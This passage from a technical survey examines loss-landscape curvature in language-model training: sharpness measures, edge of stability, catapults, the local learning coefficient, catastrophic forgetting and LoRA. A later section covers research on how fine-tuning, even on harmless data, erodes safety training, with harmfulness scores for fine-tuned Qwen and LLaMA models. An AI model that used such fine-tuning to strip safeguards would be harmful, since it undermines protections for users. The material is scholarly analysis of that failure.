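| 4 | 0.0375 | 0.5010 | 0.0375 to 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.04125 | 0.5084 | 0.0375 to 0.04125 |
| 6 | 0.039375 | 0.5045 | 0.039375 to 0.04125 |

The middle of the final range is 0.0403, which gives a critical sharpness of 49.6, close to the exact value of 50.5. During training, the search starts from the previous estimate, so it usually needs only five or six forward passes. On a bumpier surface, doubling could step over a brief rise in the loss and find a later crossing instead of the first. To get the relative critical sharpness, a researcher can run the search on a second loss, such as the pretraining loss, while taking the update direction from fine-tuning.

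Kalra and colleagues first compared the measures on small image classifiers trained from scratch. Directional and critical sharpness stayed close together throughout, which suggests that the quadratic approximation works well there. When each update used the full dataset, both stayed nearly constant early in training and then rose abruptly, while Hessian sharpness rose gradually. With smaller batches, all three rose gradually.

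The abrupt rise is a sharp transition as defined in the previous section, and it probably happens because the direction of the update changes. While training is stable, gradient descent quickly removes the error along the steepest direction, so little of the gradient points that way. Once the steps start to overshoot, the error along that direction grows and the gradient turns towards it, as it did in the valley. Anyone who plotted only critical sharpness might conclude that the loss surface had suddenly changed.

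Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. The relevant curvature is then given by the preconditioned Hessian, $P^{-1/2} H P^{-1/2}$, where $P$ holds the scaling factors. If Adam divided steps across the valley by 100 and left steps along it unchanged, the preconditioned sharpness would be 1 instead of 100. A change in Adam's running averages can therefore change the measured curvature even when the loss surface stays the same. In a language model with 100 million parameters trained from scratch, critical sharpness followed the same trends as preconditioned sharpness but was lower.

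Kalra and colleagues then applied the line search to checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B saved during 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion tokens of mid-training, a shorter stage on a more selective mix of data. Critical sharpness fell rapidly at first and then rose through the rest of both stages. This is good evidence for the direction of the trend in a realistic model, but the absolute values are less informative because the analysis used batches about 60 times smaller than those in the original training. The original Adam averages were also unavailable, so they rebuilt them over 100 steps with the weights frozen.

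One of the same checkpoints, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, shows a jump in accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 25 to 58 per cent. Kalra and colleagues describe critical sharpness as increasing continually through this stage and report no matching break. One pair of curves is limited evidence, but the jump in accuracy seems to have left little trace in the curvature.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

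On a one-dimensional loss $ax^2/2$ with curvature $a$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta a$. If the curvature is 20 and the learning rate is 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so $x$ changes sign at each step but shrinks in magnitude. At a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and the magnitude grows without limit. Training is stable only while the curvature is below $2/\eta$. In many dimensions, the direction of highest curvature crosses this threshold first.

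Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, showed that when a neural network is trained from scratch, its sharpness usually keeps rising as long as it is below the threshold $2/\eta$. They call this progressive sharpening and say they don't know why it happens. In an image classifier trained with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

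At ordinary learning rates, sharpness reaches the threshold and stops rising. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network with a learning rate of 0.01, so the threshold was 200. Once sharpness passed it, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time. The loss kept falling for about 215 steps and then spiked. On a quadratic surface, training would have diverged, but in the network the loss soon began falling again, unevenly, and sharpness stayed at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

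A larger excursion is called a catapult. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) describes how a deep network can still train at a learning rate above $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is its initial curvature, by moving to a flatter region. According to *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults* (2023), catapults happen at learning rates between $2/\lambda$ and $4/\lambda$. The paper also suggests that the edge of stability can be seen as a repeating cycle in which sharpness builds up and a catapult reduces it.

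A network with two weights can produce a catapult. Suppose its output is $w_1 w_2$ and the target is 1, so the loss is $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2/2$. Starting from weights (10, 0.11), the output is 1.1, the loss is 0.005 and the sharpness is about 100. With a learning rate of 0.03, which is between 2/100 and 4/100, the error changes sign and roughly doubles at each of the first few steps, from 0.1 to −0.2 to 0.4. The loss climbs to about 466 at the ninth step. By the tenth, the weights have moved to about (4.2, 3.2), and training then settles at a solution with a sharpness of about 6.

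In this run, the loss spikes and the curvature drops by more than 90 per cent within about a dozen steps. The network ends with an output of 1, as it would have at the nearby solution (10, 0.1), even though the spike and the drop look like a reorganization. In a large model, a catapult could also change behaviour, but a spike in loss and a drop in curvature wouldn't be enough to show that it had.

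Small batches make catapults more likely. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that training on the full dataset typically produces one pronounced spike, and that the effect is especially strong with small batches or high learning rates. A spike in a fine-tuning run may therefore reflect the batch size and learning rate more than the data.

Curvature also tends to fall late in training with cross-entropy loss, the loss used in SFT. For a choice between two tokens, the second derivative of this loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. It falls from 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 to 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.99. Cohen and colleagues attribute the late fall in sharpness to this effect. A model can therefore appear to reach a flatter solution when it has only grown more confident in answers it already gets right.

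### Curvature follows the learning-rate schedule

Since training at the edge of stability holds sharpness near $2/\eta$, changing the learning rate $\eta$ should change the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues tested this by cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. Sharpness had levelled off at about 200, but after the cut it immediately began to rise and levelled off again near 300. The data and architecture stayed the same, so the cut caused the rise.

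Larger models show the same pattern. Kalra and colleagues trained their 100-million-parameter model with a schedule that raises the learning rate during a warmup, holds it steady and then lowers it. Preconditioned sharpness fell during the warmup, stayed level while the rate was steady and rose when the rate was lowered. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined pretraining checkpoints of five openly released models. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained with this kind of schedule. In both, the estimated sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, and then the sharpness surged.

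Rofin and colleagues couldn't compute the Hessian's eigenvalues at that size, so they added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. This averages curvature over many directions instead of finding the direction where it is highest, though they checked the method against true sharpness in a model with 14 million parameters. They found the timing of the surge convincing but acknowledged that it doesn't prove causation. Other things can change when the learning rate starts to fall. In OLMo-2's mid-training, for instance, developers changed the data while lowering the learning rate to zero, so either change could explain the rise in critical sharpness.

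The learning-rate schedule alone can produce what looks like a late transition. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the threshold $2/\eta$ doubles over the first half of the run, rises fivefold over the next 40 per cent, and rises tenfold between 90 and 99 per cent. A sharpness curve that followed this threshold would look almost flat for most of the run and then rise steeply.

It is less clear how closely sharpness follows the threshold during fine-tuning. The lower learning rates of SFT typically put the threshold 10 to 100 times higher than in pretraining, and a short run may never reach it. Rofin and colleagues also note that no one has definitively proved that language models follow the same dynamics as the small networks, since language models train on random batches with adaptive optimizers and usually see each example once. The learning-rate schedule is still the first explanation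 to rule out when curvature jumps.

One way to test whether the learning-rate schedule causes a jump is to train two copies from the same checkpoint with the same data order, keeping the rate constant in one and lowering it in the other. If only the second copy shows the jump, the schedule is responsible. Another test is to start the decay 500 steps later, since a jump caused by the schedule should move with it. Rofin and colleagues avoided the problem in their own fine-tuning runs by using a constant rate after warmup.

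Sharpness also depends on momentum and batch size. For gradient descent with the standard form of momentum, the threshold is $(2 + 2\beta)/\eta$, so $\beta = 0.9$ raises it from $2/\eta$ to $3.8/\eta$. With Adam, setting the corresponding parameter to 0.9 multiplies the threshold by 19. When training uses random batches, sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value, but smaller batches tend to keep it lower.

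A shared trend can also make curvature look more informative than it is. If sharpness and a benchmark score both rise steadily through a run, they correlate strongly across checkpoints even if neither affects the other. *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (2026) acknowledges this problem for its own probe, which estimates curvature from the step size a line search accepts. Step sizes rose while sharpness fell, so part of their correlation could reflect the trend. In the image-classification runs, 56 per cent of the readings were also at the largest step the search allowed, so they carried no information about curvature. Correlating the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, instead of the raw values, would be a better test.

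### The same function with different sharpness

The two-weight network also illustrates a more basic objection to sharpness, which is that it can differ between solutions that compute the same function. The solutions (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01) all give an output of 1, so they compute the same function. At any solution, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 0 and $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The sharpness is therefore 2 at (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01), and it has no upper limit.

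Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that sharpness can change while the outputs stay the same in networks with rectified linear units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged. At any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, this rescaling can make the sharpness arbitrarily large. They were challenging the idea that flat minima generalize better to new data. Since networks with identical outputs generalize equally well, sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalizes.

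LoRA has the same symmetry. Its update is $\gamma BA$, so multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves the model unchanged, but it changes the curvature with respect to $A$ and $B$, the weights that LoRA trains. A difference in sharpness between a LoRA run and full fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about which model is in a flatter region.

Critical sharpness has the same problem. Near a solution of the two-weight network, the gradient points in the direction of highest curvature, so the line search would also return about 2 near (1, 1) and 100 near (10, 0.1). One possible remedy is to multiply curvature by the squared size of the weights, as in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In the two-weight network, the curvature with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2^2$, and multiplying it by $w_1^2$ gives 1 at every solution.

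Sharpness comparisons remain useful when the architecture and starting point are fixed, because runs from the same pretrained checkpoint begin with the same scaling and training doesn't choose among equivalent weights at random. But training can still change the balance between layers, as the catapult did. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would also pull the network from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1) and reduce its sharpness while its output hardly changed.

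Sharpness can still be used to compare runs and to measure stability, even if it doesn't measure what the model has learned. If two runs share the same architecture, starting checkpoint, optimizer and schedule, a difference in their sharpness reflects what differed between them, such as the data. If the critical learning rate is 0.04, a learning rate of 0.05 will raise the loss, whether or not some equivalent network could tolerate a higher rate.

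### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids the reparameterization objection, at least in theory. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can produce the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. In the simplest case, as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, this volume follows

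$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. (By convention it has the same symbol as an eigenvalue.)

For the loss $w^2$, the weights within the tolerance form an interval of width $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. For $w^4$, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. Reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. A lower LLC means the solution is more degenerate, that is, the weights can change more without raising the loss much.

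The Hessian doesn't capture all of these distinctions. At the origin, both $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ and $w_1^2 w_2^4$ have a Hessian of zero, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. The LLC also doesn't measure curvature. The losses $100x^2 + y^2$ and $x^2 + y^2$ have different sharpness but the same LLC, 1, because constant factors don't change the exponent.

Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. In the two-weight network, every solution has one direction in which the loss rises quadratically and one in which it stays flat, so the LLC is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

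Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint $w^*$, a sampler takes many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss, a pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise. The estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L_n$ the loss on them, $\beta$ a setting that controls how strongly the loss guides the sampler, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the sampled weights. If wandering near the checkpoint hardly raises the loss, the estimate is low.

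The estimate depends on settings that the definition doesn't contain. If the pull is too weak, the sampler may escape to a better solution, and the estimate can even become negative. If it is too strong, the sampler hardly explores. In the two-weight network, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat{\lambda} \approx \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

where $h$ is the sharpness and $\gamma$ the strength of the pull. With $n\beta = 22$ and $\gamma = 100$, this gives 0.15 at (1, 1) and 0.48 at (10, 0.1), although the true LLC is 0.5 at both. The practical estimate can thus bring back some of the dependence on scaling that the theory removes.

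Training settings also affect the LLC. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates. A researcher comparing the LLCs of two fine-tuning runs would therefore need to keep these settings the same.

### Stages in small transformers

Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect sudden changes. A Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights, puts most of that belief in regions with a low value of approximately $nL + \lambda \log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the LLC. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 50. With little data, the learner favours A because it is simpler. At about 43,000 examples, B's lower loss starts to outweigh its higher LLC.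 Around that point, another 1,000 examples shift the odds from about 90 to 1 in favour of A to about 90 to 1 in favour of B. However, gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, and nobody has established how far the prediction applies to it.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for similar changes in ordinary training. They trained two small transformers from scratch and estimated the LLC throughout. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, and the other, with about 50,000, learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They marked a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the models' structure and behaviour.

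For the language model this produced five stages:

| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use token positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token developed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict what followed it |
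| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared with all five random seeds, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one run. In three of the five runs, the last stage split further. The LLC fell during the third stage, so the model became simpler by this measure while it was developing new structure.

For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues. The Hessian statistics revealed only one of the four stage boundaries and sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the LLC. This is the best evidence here that the LLC detects something curvature misses. But two of the four boundaries were also clearly visible in the loss, so finding those did not require a new measure.

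The stages aren't sharp transitions, since the second takes 5,600 steps and the fourth takes 8,500. The heads that later form the induction mechanism begin to work together during the second stage, well before their effect on the output is measurable. The boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, how much the researchers smooth the curve and how small a slope they count as level. Hoogland and colleagues searched for matching changes after drawing the boundaries, so the match is suggestive but doesn't show that a change in degeneracy caused the new structure.

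*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimates the LLC for transformers using a sampler that adapts its step size to each weight, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the LLC to grokking. Neither paper covers further training of a pretrained model, so it remains unclear whether plateaus in the LLC would be meaningful during fine-tuning.

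Fine-tuning also makes the estimate harder to interpret. The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues found that the sampler gave stable results at checkpoints that weren't minima, provided the pull was strong enough, but they had no theoretical explanation. At the start of fine-tuning, the model may be near a minimum of the pretraining loss but far from one of the fine-tuning loss. A sampler using the fine-tuning data could then easily reach nearby weights with lower loss, which would lower the estimate for reasons unrelated to degeneracy. Using the pretraining data would avoid this at first, but the estimate would then describe a loss the model is no longer being trained to minimize.

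## What curvature reveals about forgetting and fragile fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it learned in pretraining, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Curvature helps to estimate how much worse, because a pretrained model starts near a minimum of its pretraining loss, and the curvature there determines how much that loss rises as fine-tuning moves the weights away. There is good evidence, mostly from small models, that flatter pretrained models forget less. The evidence that curvature explains why fine-tuning damages safety training is much weaker.

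### An estimate of forgetting

Let $\Delta$ be the total change in the weights during fine-tuning. By the quadratic approximation from the previous section, the pretraining loss changes by about $g^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $g$ and $H$ are its gradient and Hessian at the starting checkpoint. After long pretraining the gradient is small, which leaves

$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

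In the valley with curvature 100 across and 1 along, a step of length 0.1 from the bottom raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 if it goes across, and by 0.005 if it goes along. Even a step that goes mostly along the valley, with only 5 per cent of its squared length across, raises the loss by about 0.03, six times as much as a step entirely along it. The distance that the weights move therefore predicts forgetting poorly.

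The approximation fails if the gradient isn't small. If the slope in the direction of the step is 1, a step of 0.1 changes the loss by 0.1, 20 times the curvature term along the valley. It also fails if the weights move so far that the curvature changes on the way. In the two-weight network, moving both weights from 1 to 1.1 raises the loss by 0.022, close to the estimate of 0.02. Moving both to 2 raises it by 4.5 and moving both to 0 raises it by 0.5, but the estimate is 2 in both cases.

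The reparameterization objection is weaker here than it is against sharpness. Rescaling two layers changes both the Hessian and the $\Delta$ that produces a given change in the outputs, and the two effects cancel.

Narrow fine-tuning data should make the estimate larger, because similar examples tend to move the weights in the same direction. A hundred steps of length 0.001 in one direction move the weights 0.1 from the start, whereas a hundred steps of the same length in unrelated directions typically end about 0.01 away. If the curvature is 100 in all these directions, the estimated increase in loss is 0.5 for the first run and 0.005 for the second.

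### Flatter models forget less

If the estimate is right, a flatter pretrained model should forget less when its weights move by the same amount. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested this by pretraining OLMo models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, some with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and others with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights where the loss stays low throughout the surrounding region.

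They then fine-tuned each model at many learning rates to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. When they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on StarCoder, a dataset of code, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 in the AdamW model but only 0.1 in the SAM model.

SAM models still forgot less when the researchers compared models with the same pretraining loss, so the advantage isn't simply a result of having learned less in pretraining. The SAM models also deteriorated less when the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits or added random noise to them. Neither change involves learning, so the pretrained model itself must be less sensitive to changes in its weights. These results are strong because the researchers changed the pretraining method instead of only correlating sharpness with forgetting. However, the models were very small, and SAM may change properties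 other than sharpness.

### Catastrophic overtraining

Longer pretraining lowers the pretraining loss, but it can leave a model worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) called this catastrophic overtraining. Rofin and colleagues describe the finding as a later checkpoint doing better than an earlier one on general tasks before fine-tuning, but worse after it. The 2025 paper attributed this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights, but the cause of that sensitivity remained unclear.

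*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reproduced the effect in 60-million-parameter models pretrained on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per parameter, compared with about 570 for OLMo-2 7B. For each model, the researchers found the lowest pretraining loss it could keep while reaching a set fine-tuning loss. As pretraining improved, this loss eventually began to rise for AdamW models but kept falling for SAM models.

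Rofin and colleagues identify the learning rate, which has opposite effects in the two stages, as the source of the sensitivity. They fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH, a set of assistant dialogues, and tested them on six general tasks. Among runs that reached the same fine-tuning loss, those with higher learning rates forgot more. A lack of capacity can't fully explain this, because the runs used the same model and fitted the data equally well.

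A single gradient step on a loss with curvature $a$ shows how this can happen. If the gradient is $g$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, the weight moves by $\eta|g|$ and the loss falls by $\eta g^2(1 - a\eta/2)$. The reduction in loss per unit of movement is therefore

$$|g|\left(1 - \frac{a\eta}{2}\right)$$

With a curvature of 20, the factor in brackets is 0.9 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.5 at 0.05, so the same improvement takes almost twice as much movement at the higher rate. Raising the curvature to 100 at a learning rate of 0.01 also gives 0.5, so a sharper starting point has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

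Rofin and colleagues observed a similar pattern in OLMo 1. They measured movement as the average angle between the main directions of a layer's activations before and after fine-tuning. Within each of the first 100 updates, this angle grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but the drop in loss grew less than proportionally. Starting from a later, sharper pretraining checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

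In pretraining, by contrast, a low learning rate makes the model more prone to forgetting when it is later fine-tuned, because sharpness rises as the rate falls. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B with a fixed learning rate, forgetting surged at the same point in pretraining as sharpness. The change in representations, which had been constant across earlier checkpoints, surged there too. This suggests that the falling learning rate matters more than the number of tokens, although the evidence is correlational.

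The experiments on small OLMo models supply the intervention missing so far by changing how the models were trained. Models forgot less when their learning rate stayed high until a short final decay than when it fell gradually along a cosine curve, and a longer final decay made forgetting worse. Using SAM only during the decay gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than the same schedule without it, and took little extra compute.

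Rofin and colleagues advise using the lowest fine-tuning learning rate that doesn't hurt performance on the target task. Their experiments can't identify that rate, because they compared runs by training loss and did not examine performance on new fine-tuning examples.

### How much pretraining data to mix in

Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data. Kalra and colleagues used curvature to estimate how much they need. Suppose $L_1$ is the pretraining loss and $\Delta$ is now the direction of the next fine-tuning update. The relative critical learning rate, $\eta_c^{1\to2}$, is the smallest rate at which that update raises $L_1$, and relative critical sharpness is

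$$\lambda_c^{1\to2} = \frac{2}{\eta_c^{1\to2}}$$

A high value means even a small step would start to move the model out of the pretrained basin, the region where the pretraining loss stays low.

Relative critical sharpness reflects disagreement between the two tasks as well as curvature, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean high curvature. In the quadratic approximation, it equals $\Delta^\top H\Delta / \Delta^\top g$, where $g$ and $H$ are again the gradient and Hessian of the pretraining loss. At the point (0.01, 1) in the valley, the gradient is (1, 1), so an update along (1, 0) has a relative critical sharpness of 100. For an update along (1, −0.9), the numerator is almost the same, 100.8, but the result is 1,008 because this update hardly lowers the pretraining loss. If an update points uphill on the pretraining loss, any learning rate raises that loss and the measure is infinite.

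Kalra and colleagues started from the pretrained OLMo-2 7B and computed updates for different mixtures of mathematics and DCLM, the web text from its pretraining. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for the DCLM loss than for the other losses they tested, and adding DCLM lowered it. When the mixture was nearly all DCLM, sharpness rose instead for mathematics, GSM8K and the MMLU exam questions. The curves crossed at about 70 per cent DCLM, and this mixture allowed the largest steps without raising any of the losses.

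They then trained the model on 1 billion tokens at various mixtures and learning rates. GSM8K accuracy was generally highest with little DCLM and a high learning rate, outside the pretrained basin. MMLU accuracy was best preserved inside the basin. This is probably because GSM8K tests the specialized skill that the mathematics data teach, so a large move towards those data helps, while MMLU covers many subjects the model learned in pretraining, and a large move can damage that knowledge without replacing it. The best compromise was about 60 per cent DCLM with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

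The result is close to the predicted 70 per cent, which is encouraging for a method that takes so little compute. But the prediction comes from a single step at the starting checkpoint. Many small steps can carry a model out of the basin even if the first one would not, and pretraining data in the mixture can bring it back. The training runs also tested only one model and one specialized subject. For the broader mixture in OLMo-2's mid-training, the method suggested 60 per cent DCLM, compared with the developers' 50 per cent, but Kalra and colleagues did not test this with further training.

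### A theory of how fine-tuning damages safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain this with curvature. They measure a safety skill by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. After a small change $\Delta$, the loss of skill is about

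$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, built from the gradients of the model's log-probabilities. It plays the same role as the Hessian in the forgetting estimate. Their theory applies when $F$ is large in only a few directions, so that safety depends mainly on those.

If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, it would almost always miss the sensitive directions. In a model with a billion weights, a random direction has on average only a ten-millionth of its squared length within any given set of 100 directions. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reaches the sensitive ones anyway because curvature bends its path.

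A two-weight example shows the mechanism. Suppose safety depends on $s$, the task depends on $y$, and the fine-tuning loss is $-y + sy$. The slope along $s$ equals $y$, so it is zero at the starting point (0, 0), and the first small step changes only $y$. As $y$ grows, the slope does too, and training begins to move $s$. After a short training time $t$, $y$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $-t^2/2$. If the safety loss has a curvature of 100 along $s$, that loss is about $12.5t^4$.

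At times 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the safety loss is therefore about 0.001, 0.02 and 0.32. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. The curve is smooth and has no threshold, though someone who tested the model only occasionally might conclude that its safety had collapsed suddenly.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the loss of safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. They assume that safety is sensitive to only a few directions, that the first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them at some minimum rate. They also assume that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps and that the original model matches the ideal responses exactly, though they report that a weaker version of this last assumption is enough.

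They call this loss "structurally inevitable", but that holds only for models that meet the conditions. Their experiments offer some support for the first condition. They computed the Fisher matrix separately for each weight matrix, using 100 safe responses, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. The small sample could explain part of this, because if each response contributes one gradient, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues in their compressed matrix can be nonzero.

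They also fine-tuned two models on seven datasets. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how harmful the models' answers to 520 harmful requests were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the average ratings.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
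| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

In the GSM8K results, the damage depends heavily on the model. Fine-tuning on a hundred mathematics problems made Qwen much more harmful, but with LoRA it left LLaMA's harmfulness unchanged. The LLaMA result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

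To test whether geometry predicts the damage, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, from the change in the weights. With full fine-tuning, the score was substantially higher for bad medical advice and openly harmful examples than for benign data. But it did not single out 100 instruction-following examples that looked harmless and did a lot of damage, and it did not clearly track harmfulness in the LoRA runs. Because the score requires the changed weights, researchers can calculate it only after fine-tuning, though they can do so before a safety test.

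None of this tests the central claim that curvature bends the path of fine-tuning toward the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not compute the third condition because it required too much computation. The overlap score measures only where the weights ended up, so it would also be high if fine-tuning had moved in the sensitive directions from the start. Saving frequent checkpoints could distinguish the two cases. Early movement in the sensitive directions should grow in proportion to time if the first gradient points that way, and with the square of time if curvature is responsible.

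### Narrow fine-tuning and "spectral bifurcation"

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, an ICML 2026 paper, also connects curvature to the loss of broader abilities. It describes a pattern called trajectory lock-in, in which runs with the same training conditions fall on one curve when broad performance is plotted against loss on a narrow task. Many methods meant to stabilize training mostly change how fast a run moves along that curve, so a run that seems to preserve more of the model's abilities may just have learned less of the task.

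The paper also reports that runs whose weights have moved equally far can differ greatly in broad performance. The forgetting estimate predicts this, since a step of 0.1 in the valley can raise the loss by 0.5 or 0.005, depending on its direction.

According to the paper, training needs a "spectral bifurcation" to escape the curve, meaning a qualitative turn of the updates towards directions with lower curvature. The model can then fit the narrow task equally well while losing less of its general ability. "Spectral" refers to the eigenvalues that describe curvature, and a bifurcation is normally a qualitative change in how a system behaves as some setting passes a critical value. Despite the name, the paper's definition does not require the turn to happen within a few steps.

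The paper reports observing the lock-in and the unequal effects of equal movement across several model scales and types of data. The claim that escape requires a change of direction is stronger than these observations. If every run that escaped had changed direction, that would show that the two occur together, but it would not rule out other ways to escape. A proof could rule them out, but only under its own assumptions.

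Lock-in can also be reconciled with the finding that a lower learning rate preserves more general ability at the same fine-tuning loss, if the learning rate is one of the training conditions that must stay fixed for runs to share a curve. Each learning rate would then have its own curve, and lowering the rate would be one way to reach a better curve.

### Negative curvature in LoRA

Curvature can show whether fine-tuning could still improve a model, as well as how much moving away from a pretrained solution raises the loss. Negative curvature means that the loss bends downward in some direction, so the model could improve by moving either way along it, even if the slope there is zero. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, looked for negative curvature at different LoRA ranks.

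The researchers fine-tuned MPNet-base, a small language model, on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They used LoRA to change a single weight matrix and measured the curvature in 24 fixed directions for that matrix. At the start, the curvature was negative in 8 of these directions. The table shows averages over three random seeds after ten epochs.

| LoRA rank | Directions with negative curvature | Lowest curvature | Loss |
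|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | −0.49 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.839 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.793 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.783 |
| 256 | 0 | 0.24 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.771 |

The remaining negative curvature at rank 4 is weak, about a twentieth of its initial size. Slow training probably isn't the only cause, because the average number of negative directions was slightly lower halfway through training, at 1.33. Zhang and colleagues measured curvature for unrestricted changes to the matrix, which a rank-4 update may be unable to make. The low-rank model may therefore have stopped where the loss could still fall if LoRA allowed updates in more directions.

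The results don't show a threshold. This measurement included no rank between 4 and 64, and the 24 directions are a tiny sample of those available. The loss also keeps falling from rank 64 to rank 256, although the sample has no negative curvature left.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high enough rank removes misleading local minima, where training could get stuck at a loss above the best possible. They assume that the curvature for the relevant low-rank changes always lies between two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Rearranged, their condition is

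$$\frac{r}{r_\star} > \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the LoRA rank and $r_\star$ is the rank of the best solution. If the curvature varies threefold, the rank must be more than 4 times $r_\star$. If it varies fiftyfold, the rank must be more than 2,401 times $r_\star$.

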